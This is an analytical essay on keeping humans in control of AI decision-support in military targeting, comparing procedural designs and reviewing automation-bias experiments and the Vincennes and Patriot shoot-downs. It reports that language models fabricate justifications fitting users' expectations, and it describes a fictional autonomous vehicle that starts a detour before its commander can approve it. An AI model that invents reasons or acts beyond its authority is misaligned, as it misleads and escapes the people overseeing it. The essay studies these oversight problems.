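In a human-first order, an analyst watches the drone video and listens to the call without seeing any labels or scores, then records what the object is, how sure he or she is, and why. The system shows its output only after that. If the two agree, the case goes to the next step. If they disagree, a second analyst reviews the case or the drone keeps watching, and the truck stays off the target list until someone resolves the difference.

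Without a written record, the analyst can quietly revise a first impression to match the machine's answer. The record also has to commit the analyst to a judgment, because someone in a hurry could write "vehicle, unsure" every time and go straight to the machine's answer. A disagreement between the analyst and the machine shows that a case needs more time, but not which of them is right. If software chose a ninety-second clip from a thousand hours of video, the analyst already knows, before writing anything, that the software found something in it.

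Human-first order takes a lot of work, because every case needs a full human judgement and then a comparison. An army could limit it to nominations, or use it on a random one case in ten. Sampling wouldn't protect the other nine cases from the software's influence, but engineers could use the sampled judgements, made without that influence, as one check on calibration. Experimenters have tested whether judging first improves the final decision.

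The staff can go further and finish a whole plan before any software comments on it. The software then acts as a critic, looking for evidence against the staff's conclusions, enemy moves that would defeat the plan, and places the staff have overlooked. The staff answer each objection or change the plan, and the commander reads the objections and answers before deciding. If the rules say that an unanswered objection blocks approval, the software can delay a strike but not start one. In the truck example, the software might report that forty other calls that week mentioned a "load" and that all of them were about vegetables.

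*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) lists such "red-teaming" of plans and intelligence findings among the uses that governments and companies have proposed or already offer. One example is REASON, a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. It is meant to evaluate and challenge analysts' conclusions so that their reports make better use of evidence.

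A bad objection usually wastes only time, as a false warning to troops does. The critic should be most useful when a staff is so short of time that it develops only one course of action and has nothing to compare it with. Software could instead rank possible courses of action before the staff develops any. This would save more time, but nobody would have an independent plan to compare with the ranking.

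Language models are unreliable critics, though. Probasco and colleagues warn that the models fabricate justifications that fit what users expect, and that such explanations make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. A model could also produce twenty empty objections, or one mild objection that makes the plan look good. If each objection had to cite an image or document that the staff can open, they could spot many of the empty ones.

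### Deciding in advance

Some designs shift work from the people handling each case to those who set the terms beforehand. Annett and Giordano, of the US National Defense University, call theirs Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. The organisation gives the software less autonomy on missions where the risk is high and more where time is short. At a defined "escalation threshold", the software must stop until a person has reviewed the case. Outputs must be transparent, and a log records decisions so that others can audit them.

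Annett and Giordano observe that delays and obstacles used to force commanders to pause and think, and that AI removes many of them. A checkpoint deliberately restores a delay, but their model doesn't specify the thresholds for triggering one. If the threshold were the first proposal to attack something, someone would have to review the truck when it was nominated as a target. If it were any expected harm to civilians, the truck would already have a target folder, a rank and a recommended weapon before anyone had to review it.

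Annett and Giordano also accept that human work moves earlier as autonomy increases. With an assistive tool, operators interpret and validate each output. With software that executes limited tasks under supervision, they need planned intervention points and enforced reviews. For the most autonomous systems, the remaining safeguards are testing before deployment, institutional control and limits in doctrine. Annett and Giordano define meaningful involvement as the ability to understand, challenge or override outputs at the point of decision "or through upstream design authority". Under the second part of that definition, an official who approved the software's rules last year could count as meaningfully involved in today's strike without knowing anything about the target.

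Hepworth and colleagues welcome the move away from the moment of action. They define "meaningful human control" as direct supervision of a machine by a person who can intervene. They argue that this suits war badly because constant supervision needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and prevents the machine from acting at full speed. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, which would extend mission command to machines. In mission command, a commander states the purpose, the desired result and the limits, and subordinates work out how to achieve that result.

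They illustrate this with an invented story about a wounded soldier. Enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander orders an uncrewed ground vehicle to take him to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one, and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander picks the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its risk of detection rises above normal limits. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, it must notify the commander and make a recommendation. The vehicle repeats the mission back and leaves.

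When dust threatens to reveal the vehicle, it decides alone to slow down, because this adds just 2 or 3 per cent. When a fallen tree blocks the track, the detour would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle reports it. The message doesn't get through, and the vehicle starts the detour anyway. The commander receives the report partway through the detour and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well, and for a bleeding soldier it probably is. But the vehicle gained freedom just when nobody could stop it, and the commander approved the decision only afterwards. Waiting could have killed the soldier. If the vehicle had instead been armed and looking for the flatbed, with a limit that concerned civilians rather than minutes, waiting would usually have meant only losing the chance to strike a truck. The Pentagon's rule that an autonomous weapon must break off or ask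 for input in such cases is more cautious. An army that adopts meaningful human command therefore has to decide, for each kind of mission, what a machine does when it loses contact.

The story is also weak evidence that machines can take this kind of order. Bunker had earlier answered "yes and no" to whether a machine can work from a commander's intent. Hepworth and colleagues revise that answer to "yes", based on a vehicle they describe as fictional. They acknowledge that nobody has yet properly defined or measured a machine's understanding of a mission. They also warn that soldiers may read intentions into a quirk. For example, a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant may seem attached to him when in fact its programming gives too much weight to familiar data.

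*AI for Military Decision-Making*, a CSET brief by Probasco and colleagues, recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their staffs may use decision-support software. For example, an order might allow nominations in open farmland until 18:00, but only detections inside the town. The authorisation ends at 18:00 or when the fighting reaches the town, whichever comes first. The staff also review it when conditions change in a way that could affect the software, such as snowfall or a new kind of camouflage.

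The US Navy already handles its Close-in Weapons System this way. The gun, which defends ships at short range, can fire by itself, but crews switch on that setting only under strict conditions and by a well-known protocol. Probasco and colleagues want similar rules for software that advises people. They also want armed forces to train and qualify operators, certify units repeatedly, and record errors and harm. But this design depends on somebody noticing when conditions have changed, and they acknowledge that operators can't always see a system's performance getting worse. An authorisation also doesn't cover how an analyst should treat an output while the software is on, so it works better alongside a gate or a human-first order than alone.

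The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is a toolkit of best practices for policymakers, developers and users of military AI. Bode, who directs the project, objects to relying on a person at the end of the process. She argues that people shape a system's outputs from its design onwards, so safeguards should start there too. The team first asked officials, developers and other interested parties which practices they favoured. *Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze and Bode, 2025) collects the answers, and its first theme is that AI should not replace human decisions, especially on the use of force. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the map has eight themes, and the team discussed it at two workshops before publishing the toolkit in January 2026. This process can show which practices participants support, but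 not whether those practices reduce mistakes.

### The designs compared

None of these proposals comes with measured staff times. The last column is a rough estimate from the work each procedure requires.

| Design | Where outputs enter | Failure it addresses | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit by stage | While staff gather and analyse information, but not at nomination, ranking or weapon choice | Recommendations that steer the choice of target | High: staff nominate, rank and match weapons themselves |
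| Confidence gate | Every step before authorisation, with human checks on low scores | Long queues, and doubtful outputs that nobody checks | Low to high, depending on how many outputs fall below the gate |
| Human-first order | After a person has recorded a judgement on the same question | Analysts who adopt the machine's view before forming their own | Very high: a full judgement on each case, then a comparison |
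| Machine as critic | After the staff have made a plan | Overlooked evidence and untested plans | High: normal planning, plus time to answer objections |
| SYNTHComm | Any step, with mandatory review at set thresholds | Passive monitoring and unclear responsibility | Moderate: reviews at checkpoints, plus audits |
| Meaningful human command | During mission planning, then throughout the mission within set limits | Jammed links and the delays of constant supervision | Low during the mission, high beforehand for training and certification |
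| Limits of time, place and context | Whichever steps the commander has authorised for that area and period | Use of software in conditions that don't suit it | Low per case, with continuing work on training and certification |

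## Does it matter whether the machine gives information or a recommendation?

Limiting software to gathering and analysing information makes sense only if people cope better with its mistakes when it informs them than when it tells them what to do. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tested this since at least 1990. Their results suggest that a correct recommendation helps people more than correct information does, but that a wrong recommendation does more harm than wrong information, and that the harm grows as automation moves from analysing a situation to selecting an action. The evidence for the benefit is good, but the evidence for the harm comes from a few small experiments, and some results contradict it.

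Crocoll and Coury's *Status or Recommendation* (1990) used a simulated air-defence task to compare an aid that reported status with one that made recommendations. Participants performed better with more support, as long as the aid worked. The later studies provide more evidence about what happens when it doesn't.

### Pilots with a faulty display

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested 27 commercial pilots in a moving flight simulator. Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small wing at the back, and the two call for different responses. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended a response. Each pilot flew 20 approaches: eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice.

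Both displays helped when they were right. When they were wrong, both groups did worse than the pilots who had no aid, and the command display hurt performance more than the status display. Wrong information also did more harm when pilots were less familiar with the type of icing. The simulator reproduced the shaking that ice causes, so pilots with a faulty display could feel evidence against it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, attribute most of the harm to pilots who followed the display anyway, which is automation bias in the strict sense.

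Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in a project paper that Sarter co-wrote, report that the aircraft stalled in 30 per cent of cases without an aid, 18 per cent with accurate information and 89 per cent with inaccurate information. These figures don't separate the two displays, so they can't show how much worse the command display was.

The displays were right about 70 per cent of the time. If the same stall rates held throughout, pilots with an aid would stall in roughly 39 per cent of cases (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), which is worse than with no aid. An aid can therefore help on most flights and still make flying more dangerous overall. To break even, a display would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time. Even that may be too low, because pilots would probably trust a more reliable display more and check it less.

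In the truck example, the colonel gets no physical sign when the software is wrong. The evidence against its output may be in a report on somebody else's screen, or nobody may have collected it.

Bragg and colleagues think a command display, which recommends an action, may be better when a pilot must act at once, even if that risks a wrong action in some cases. They think a status display may be better when a wrong action would have very serious consequences or when there is time to think. Both conditions apply to a flatbed parked under trees.

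### A targeting task and a contrary result

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied a task closer to targeting, in which participants paired targets with firing units in a command simulation. One aid organised the information, and three others helped with the decision to different degrees. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, every aid improved performance when its advice was accurate. When the advice was wrong, decisions were less accurate than with no aid, and accuracy fell furthest when the aid named a single best decision. This suggests that the form of a recommendation matters as well as its presence. A colonel who sees "artillery, recommended" is closer to that worst condition than one who sees three weapons compared.

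Manzey and colleagues expected to find the same thing, and in one important respect they didn't. They had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, such as a valve in the oxygen supply, the student had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the system by hand for the 60 seconds that the repair took. Some students had no aid. The others had one of three:

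- an aid that diagnosed the fault
- an aid that diagnosed the fault and listed the actions to take
- an aid that also carried out those actions once the student confirmed them

Students could check a diagnosis by opening the relevant readings, usually two to four, which each stayed on screen for ten seconds.

All the aids improved performance. But students also trusted every aid too readily, so giving them only a diagnosis did not prevent automation bias, possibly because the diagnosis nearly settled the action. A student who believes that a valve is blocked knows which repair to order. This does not easily explain the results for pilots, however, because a trained pilot who believes that the tailplane is iced also knows roughly what to do, and yet the command display still did more harm.

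A second experiment looked at how people came to accept wrong advice. Some didn't check all the readings. Others saw a reading that contradicted the aid but discounted it, and still others looked straight at such a reading without taking it in. Giving the colonel access to the drone video and time to watch it addresses only the failure to check.

Training may help more. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier studies of the same kind of task, in which 21 per cent of participants in one and 75 per cent in the other followed an aid's wrong diagnosis, most of them without checking it properly. Participants who had never seen the aid fail in training were the most likely to skip the checks. An army could therefore plant errors in exercises, though it would need to watch for staff who then start rejecting correct outputs too.

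An experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) contradicts the pattern more directly. It compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the user vetoed them. People using the veto aid coped better when the system failed, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. The pattern would lead us to expect the opposite, since the veto aid ranks higher on the ten-level scale of automation. The result suggests that people check more carefully when they know the machine is about to act. It doesn't show that a veto is safer than approval because, as Manzey and colleagues warn, time pressure differed between the two conditions and practice had a strong effect.

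### What the pooled results measure

Researchers still rely on these older experiments. Johnson (2025), writing about industrial systems, cites a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues as evidence that more automation improves routine performance but worsens recovery from failure. The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, most of them with students. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a rank correlation. A value of +1 means that scores rose with every increase in automation, −1 means that they fell with every increase, and 0 means no consistent relation.

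| As automation increases | Experiments with data | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| How hard people say the work is | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The team then looked separately at the six experiments that crossed what they called a critical boundary, between analysing information and selecting an action. In these, the correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The team's explanation was that choosing actions keeps a person's understanding of the situation up to date, and that people lose this understanding when the machine chooses for them. They found no safe middle level of automation, but advised keeping people involved in selecting actions wherever they might have to take over.

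That −0.90 correlation gives weaker support than it seems to for letting software detect targets but not nominate them, because it describes what happens when the automation stops completely and a person has to do the job by hand. The danger on the farm road is software that keeps running and is wrong. The team counted acceptance of wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness, and the average correlation for awareness was much weaker.

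Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. In one of these, the space-capsule experiment, students struggled to take over only if they had used the aid that carried out actions, not the one that just recommended them. The drop in performance therefore came one step later than the supposed boundary between information and recommendation.

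Armies have to prepare for breakdowns, but the evidence that wrong recommendations are worse than wrong information comes mainly from two experiments, one with pilots and one with a targeting task. None of the 18 experiments trained people by letting the automation fail first, so failures might do less harm when crews have had that training.

Jamieson and Skraaning have a more basic doubt. They accept that the meta-analysis chose its studies reasonably, but don't think such experiments can predict how people will perform in a complex workplace. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, with behaviour that emerges from many interactions. A targeting staff is such a system, in which analysts, lawyers and several programs interact while an enemy tries to mislead them all. Jamieson and Skraaning would rather draw design principles from evidence gathered in complex settings.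 Their objection weakens the case for a fixed boundary, but it also weakens any claim that a recommendation tool is safe because it did well in a small trial.

### Software that talks

None of the founding experiments used a language model, so their findings apply to one only by analogy, and the analogy fails in at least one place. A status display can't recommend anything because its designers gave it no way to, whereas a language model can move from giving information to recommending an action within a sentence. An analyst might ask it to summarise what is known about the truck, and then ask what the model would do. Designers can instruct the model to refuse the second question, but a summary that ends with "the load will move before noon, which leaves about four hours" already encourages the analyst to hurry.

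A recommendation from such a model also comes with fluent reasons, and it isn't obvious whether these help. In a 2024 experiment, participants accepted or rejected automated advice on a series of missions. They judged the advice more accurately and decided faster when the system showed more of the basis for it. Stating that the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident made no overall difference. Participants did take the stated confidence into account, but when it was lower they were more likely to reject good advice as well as bad. The gains from seeing the system's reasons depend on those being its real reasons, and CSET warned that language models can make theirs up.

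Nobody seems to have published a military experiment that gives two groups of officers the same cases and the same model, with the same planted errors, but shows one group only the model's findings and the other its recommendation as well. The experiment should run long enough for officers to get used to the system, and should include cases where the right answer is to do nothing. Until someone runs it, the older experiments are a reason for caution about recommendations, but they can't show how much caution a particular model needs.

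### When information works as a recommendation

During the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, investigators found that operators had noticed that the system was unreliable but still complied with its threat classification. In terms of the four stages, a classification is analysis, because it identifies an object without recommending that the crew fire. But a crew that believes a missile is coming has very little time and one obvious response. Its problem is both urgent and high-stakes, so the advice to use commands for urgent problems and status displays for high-stakes ones doesn't help it much.

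The Patriot case suggests a better way to draw the line. An output works as a recommendation when the person reading it already knows what to do about it. The colonel's staff learn very little about what to do from the label "truck". They learn a great deal from "munitions carrier" if the commander has put munitions carriers at the top of the priority list, and much less if the commander has ordered units to follow such trucks back to their depot. An army therefore can't permanently sort its software into tools that inform and tools that recommend. It has to look at each output alongside the orders in force that day.

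A red box on a map raises the same difficulty, and makes it worse because red means enemy on many military maps. A grey outline marked "flatbed truck, parked" describes roughly what the drone recorded, while a red one adds the conclusion that the truck is the enemy's, which isn't in the sensor data. The box also draws attention away from everything outside it, such as the family in the farmhouse yard. Missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it is called an omission error, and putting senior people at the screen may not prevent it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

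Ranked lists are harder to deal with, because a ranking seldom contains a claim that anyone can show to be false. The pilots could feel that a display was wrong, but no report on the colonel's desk will contradict the truck's place at number three, since it might reasonably have been fifth or fifteenth. People can keep following a bad ranking without showing automation bias as researchers define it, because they have no other evidence that the ranking is bad.

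Removing the ranking can also cause officers to miss important targets. Suppose an officer has time to read only ten of the forty targets on a list. If the order is random, each target has a one-in-four chance of being read. A ranking that puts the most important targets in the top ten more often than that is an improvement, even if it is far from perfect. Listing targets by time of detection is no more neutral than ranking them by importance, because it favours whatever the drones flew over first or most recently.

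A compromise is to give the officer the software's top eight entries and two drawn at random from the other thirty-two, without marking which are which. Each lower entry then has a one-in-sixteen chance of being read. This gives little protection to any single target, but after a few weeks the staff could count how often a randomly chosen entry turned out to matter more than one near the top, which they could not learn from the top entries alone.

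The same approach would show which other displays work as recommendations. In an exercise, trainers could plant one error, such as an ambulance identified as a munitions carrier, and show it to different teams as a plain label, a red box or an explicit proposal to strike. If the teams nominate the ambulance about equally often in all three versions, a rule that bans the proposal but allows the box does very little to prevent mistaken nominations.

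## Does it matter whether people judge before or after they see the output?

When the machine is wrong, people who judge a case before seeing its advice make better initial judgements than people who see the advice first. But many of them change their answers once they see the advice, and in the most direct test so far, their final decisions were not clearly better than those of the other group.

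Few experiments vary the order. Psychologists usually ask everyone to answer, show them some advice and ask again, because the change between the two answers measures how much the advice influenced them. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which tests advice from several AIs at once, calls this a classic framework. Since everyone in such a study answers before seeing the advice, the results show how often people give up their own judgement, but not whether they would have done worse if they had seen the machine's answer first.

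### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment that used this method with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these ten, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in training.

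The comparison group was 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. They came from an earlier survey that gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*).

In the easier rounds, where people could see every feature they needed, the civilians followed wrong AI advice about 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. The cadets' figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 12 per cent, but the gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

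Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap, but accept that they can't prove it. Skill could also explain it. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52 per cent, about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became common, and came from nine countries, while the cadets were all at one American academy.

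The cadets did at least respond to how the source was described, changing their answers almost twice as often when told it had been extensively tested. The description made little difference to how often the young civilians changed theirs.

The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. It can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

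Kahn and colleagues report almost identical rates of aversion in the two groups, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians, but these figures probably overstate distrust. They are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of those, so the cadets' figure, taken literally, means they rejected correct advice nine times in ten. People who scored 77 per cent in practice can't have been wrong that often initially, so the count seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

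In the larger survey, people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about the technology trust it before they have learned its limits. If they are right, officers may be most likely to trust AI too much just after a short introductory course. The 16 per cent figure is based on few people, though, since only 25 of about 9,000 respondents answered both questions on AI correctly.

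Changing an answer can improve it, because the advice is sometimes right. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes made by those with little background in AI improved the answer, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most background. This is more encouraging than a low rate of switching, which can result from stubbornness rather than judgement.

### What a change of mind costs

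People switched far more often in a harder task. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight aerial photographs, each marked as enemies or civilians, for about two-thirds of a second each. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

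The experimenters had shown participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and had programmed the robot to admit that it could make mistakes. Even so, when the robot disagreed with their initial identification, 135 students reversed it in 58.3 per cent of cases, and 423 online volunteers did so in 67.3 per cent. In those trials, the students' accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent and the volunteers' from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The results differed little between advice from a humanoid robot and advice from a plain text box.

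In an invented example of how random advice does this damage, an analyst must label each of 100 trucks as military or civilian, and the software's answers are no better than coin tosses.

1. Working alone, the analyst labels 70 trucks correctly and 30 incorrectly.
2. The software disagrees about half of the trucks, which is 50. The analyst was right about 35 of these and wrong about 15.
3. The analyst switches in 60 per cent of disagreements. This spoils 21 correct labels (0.6 × 35) and repairs 9 incorrect ones (0.6 × 15).
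4. The final number of correct labels is 70 − 21 + 9 = 58.

Accuracy has fallen from 70 to 58 per cent, even though the analyst judged every truck before seeing the software's answer.

The same steps give a general rule. If the person is right with probability *p* and the machine with probability *q*, and the person switches in a share *s* of disagreements, the final accuracy is *p* + *s*(*q* − *p*). Here that is 0.7 + 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.7) = 0.58. With software that is right 90 per cent of the time, the same habit would raise accuracy from 70 to 82 per cent. Switching therefore helps only if the machine is better than the person at this particular task, and the analyst may have no way of knowing whether it is.

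The rule assumes that people switch equally often whether their first answer was right or wrong, but Holbrook and colleagues found that participants were less likely to abandon a right answer. Those who switched had also been less confident in their first answer, at about 50 out of 100, compared with 66 or 67 for those who kept it. Participants were also less willing to switch if their first answer had been "civilian". Advice to attack may therefore influence people less than advice to hold back, though the pictures of children probably encouraged that caution.

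Agreement can mislead people too. When the robot happened to agree with them, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. In the truck example, the software would agree by luck with 15 of the analyst's 30 mistakes. If a procedure passes every agreed case to the next step, it would include those 15 mistakes, and the analyst would be more confident in them than before.

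### Swapping the order

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested both orders. In the study, 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty, using witness statements that pointed clearly one way. Half gave their own judgement first and then saw an AI's assessment, which they could confirm or modify. The other half did this in reverse order. The AI was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. The table gives the share of each group who judged correctly.

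| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: own judgement | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| AI wrong: decision with the AI's assessment on screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| AI right: own judgement correct in both cases | 35.1% | 63.2% |

The first row is the best evidence for having people judge before they see the output, and the second is the best evidence against relying on that order. The people who judged first lost most of their advantage as soon as they saw the wrong assessment. Their remaining nine-point advantage was not statistically significant. With about 75 people in each group, the result is compatible with anything from slight harm to a benefit of more than 20 points.

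Of the 74 people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong answer, only 10 ended up agreeing with it, while 32 gave the correct verdict. The other 32 must have chosen "medium", the only remaining option. This kind of compromise could be dangerous in targeting. An analyst who first writes that a truck is civilian and then changes that to "possibly military" hasn't accepted the software's answer, but may have kept the truck on the target list.

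A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases each, gave much the same result. Where the statements suggested innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100, compared with 28 for those who had already seen the AI's assessment. With the assessment on screen, 31.3 per cent of those who had judged first and 29.5 per cent of the others decided all three such cases correctly. This measure is strict, because someone who got two of the three right counted as inaccurate, but it shows no sign that the order still mattered once everyone had seen the assessment.

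Other researchers have found a lasting benefit. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that make people think before they can accept advice. According to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, they recruited 200 people through a website for paid online tasks and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it. When the AI was wrong, people who answered before seeing its suggestion did better and followed it less often than those who saw the suggestion first. Forcing designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning, though Agudo and colleagues point out that no group escaped automation bias completely. They also describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss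 court or be arrested again. Those who judged both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate were the most accurate.

The tasks may explain part of the difference. A person who doesn't know how much carbohydrate a lentil contains has to work something out before answering, and that effort may make the answer easier to defend. Agudo and colleagues deliberately used easy cases, which people may have decided without thinking hard about their reasons. If this is right, having analysts judge first should work better when they must write down their evidence as well as their answer, but these experiments didn't test that.

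### Who settles a disagreement

Based on their results, Agudo and colleagues suggest having a person judge first, using the AI as a second opinion, and letting a third party decide when the two disagree.

In the truck example, the 50 disputed trucks would go to a second analyst who sees neither answer. If that analyst is also right 70 per cent of the time, they judge 35 of the 50 correctly. The first analyst and the software were both right on another 35, so the total is 70 and the random software does no harm. But the staff have made 150 judgements to get the result that 100 would have given them without the software.

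Better software makes the extra work more worthwhile. If the software is right 90 per cent of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the analyst's, they will disagree about 34 trucks. Having a second analyst settle the disagreements brings the total to about 87 correct, compared with 82 if the first analyst settles them and switches to the software's answer 60 per cent of the time. At ten minutes a judgement, the first round takes nearly 17 hours and the second adds almost six. These figures are optimistic, because disputed cases tend to be hard and the second analyst would probably get fewer than 70 per cent of them right. Following the software every time would get 90 right, so an army with software that good would also have to ask what its analysts add.

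Designs that reduce overreliance can be unpopular as well as slow. *To Trust or to Think* reports that participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and that the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. A tired staff that dislikes a procedure will find ways around it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes a lighter method, tested on finding the shortest route through a network and on correcting short texts. The AI gave its suggestion with only part of the explanation. People still saw the suggestion before they judged, but they had to complete the reasoning themselves, and they relied less on wrong suggestions.

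It is less certain how much people lose from good advice by judging first. The last row of the table shows 35.1 per cent correct among those who judged first and 63.2 per cent among those who had seen the AI's correct assessment. Because the first group hadn't yet received that assessment, the gap measures the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of judging first. The second experiment found no significant difference of this kind. The harm comes later, if people stick to their first answer after good advice arrives. In the truck example, the analyst who switches in only 60 per cent of disagreements gives up eight of the twenty points that 90-per-cent software could have added.

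### From volunteers to a staff under fire

Most of these participants were students or people answering questions online for small sums. Holbrook and colleagues state that their task doesn't resemble real military identification. The cadets' results suggest that trained people follow wrong advice less readily than volunteers do. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in military settings, no participant advised by a robot reported following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But people aren't always aware of what has influenced them, so such accounts are weaker evidence than a count of changed answers.

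Expertise doesn't remove the effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathologists, who made their own estimates from tissue images and then revised them with an AI's estimate in view. On average, the revised estimates fell about halfway between the two, slightly closer to the pathologists' own. They moved further toward the AI's estimate when they were short of time. A staff under fire has less time than a pathologist, so having people judge first may protect their judgement less in combat, when commanders most need it.

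The software in the experiments was also probably less reliable than anything an army would field. Its advice was wrong between a third and half of the time, which gave alert participants reason to be suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. An analyst who has agreed with the machine 200 times in a row may put little thought into the judgement they make before seeing its output.

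Routine use can differ greatly from the laboratory. In the first Spanish experiment, only 17 per cent of participants went along with the AI's wrong assessment. The experimenters modelled their task on RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there disagree with its estimates only 3.2 per cent of the time. Such high agreement would be reasonable if the software were nearly always right, but Agudo and colleagues report that only about two in ten of the prisoners it classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials see the software's estimate first, and nobody has shown how often they would disagree if they had to record their own beforehand.

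## What happened when machine outputs entered early in recent wars?

There is a count of how often prison officials in Catalonia overrule their software, but armed forces at war rarely publish one. The evidence from combat therefore comes from accident inquiries, anonymous officers, company claims and official denials. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) reviewed American, Ukrainian and Israeli systems and warned that outsiders can rarely tell what part the software played in a particular attack. Two older failures in air defence are better understood, because governments investigated them and published the results.

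### Vincennes and Patriot

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard. Aegis, the ship's combat system, was used in the first steps of the kill chain. It detected and tracked the aircraft and displayed its altitude and transponder code.

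Navy investigators compared the Aegis system's recordings with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian code. Crew members had told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. One had also reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still picking up an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The investigators blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack, which shaped how the crew interpreted everything else. Aegis got the measurements right, but Kahn and colleagues overstate this when they credit it with identifying the aircraft correctly.

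The way the system displayed its output made things worse. The large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude, so someone had to compare successive numbers on a small display, during a gun battle, to learn whether the aircraft was climbing. The captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's system had wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew accepted the classification, thought they were the target, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British board of inquiry blamed classification criteria that were too broad, a probable failure of the Tornado's identification signal, and the battery's lack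 of the communications equipment it needed to check with other units. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, added that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software.

On 2 April another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers made ready, and that the system then fired without a separate order to fire because it was in automatic mode.

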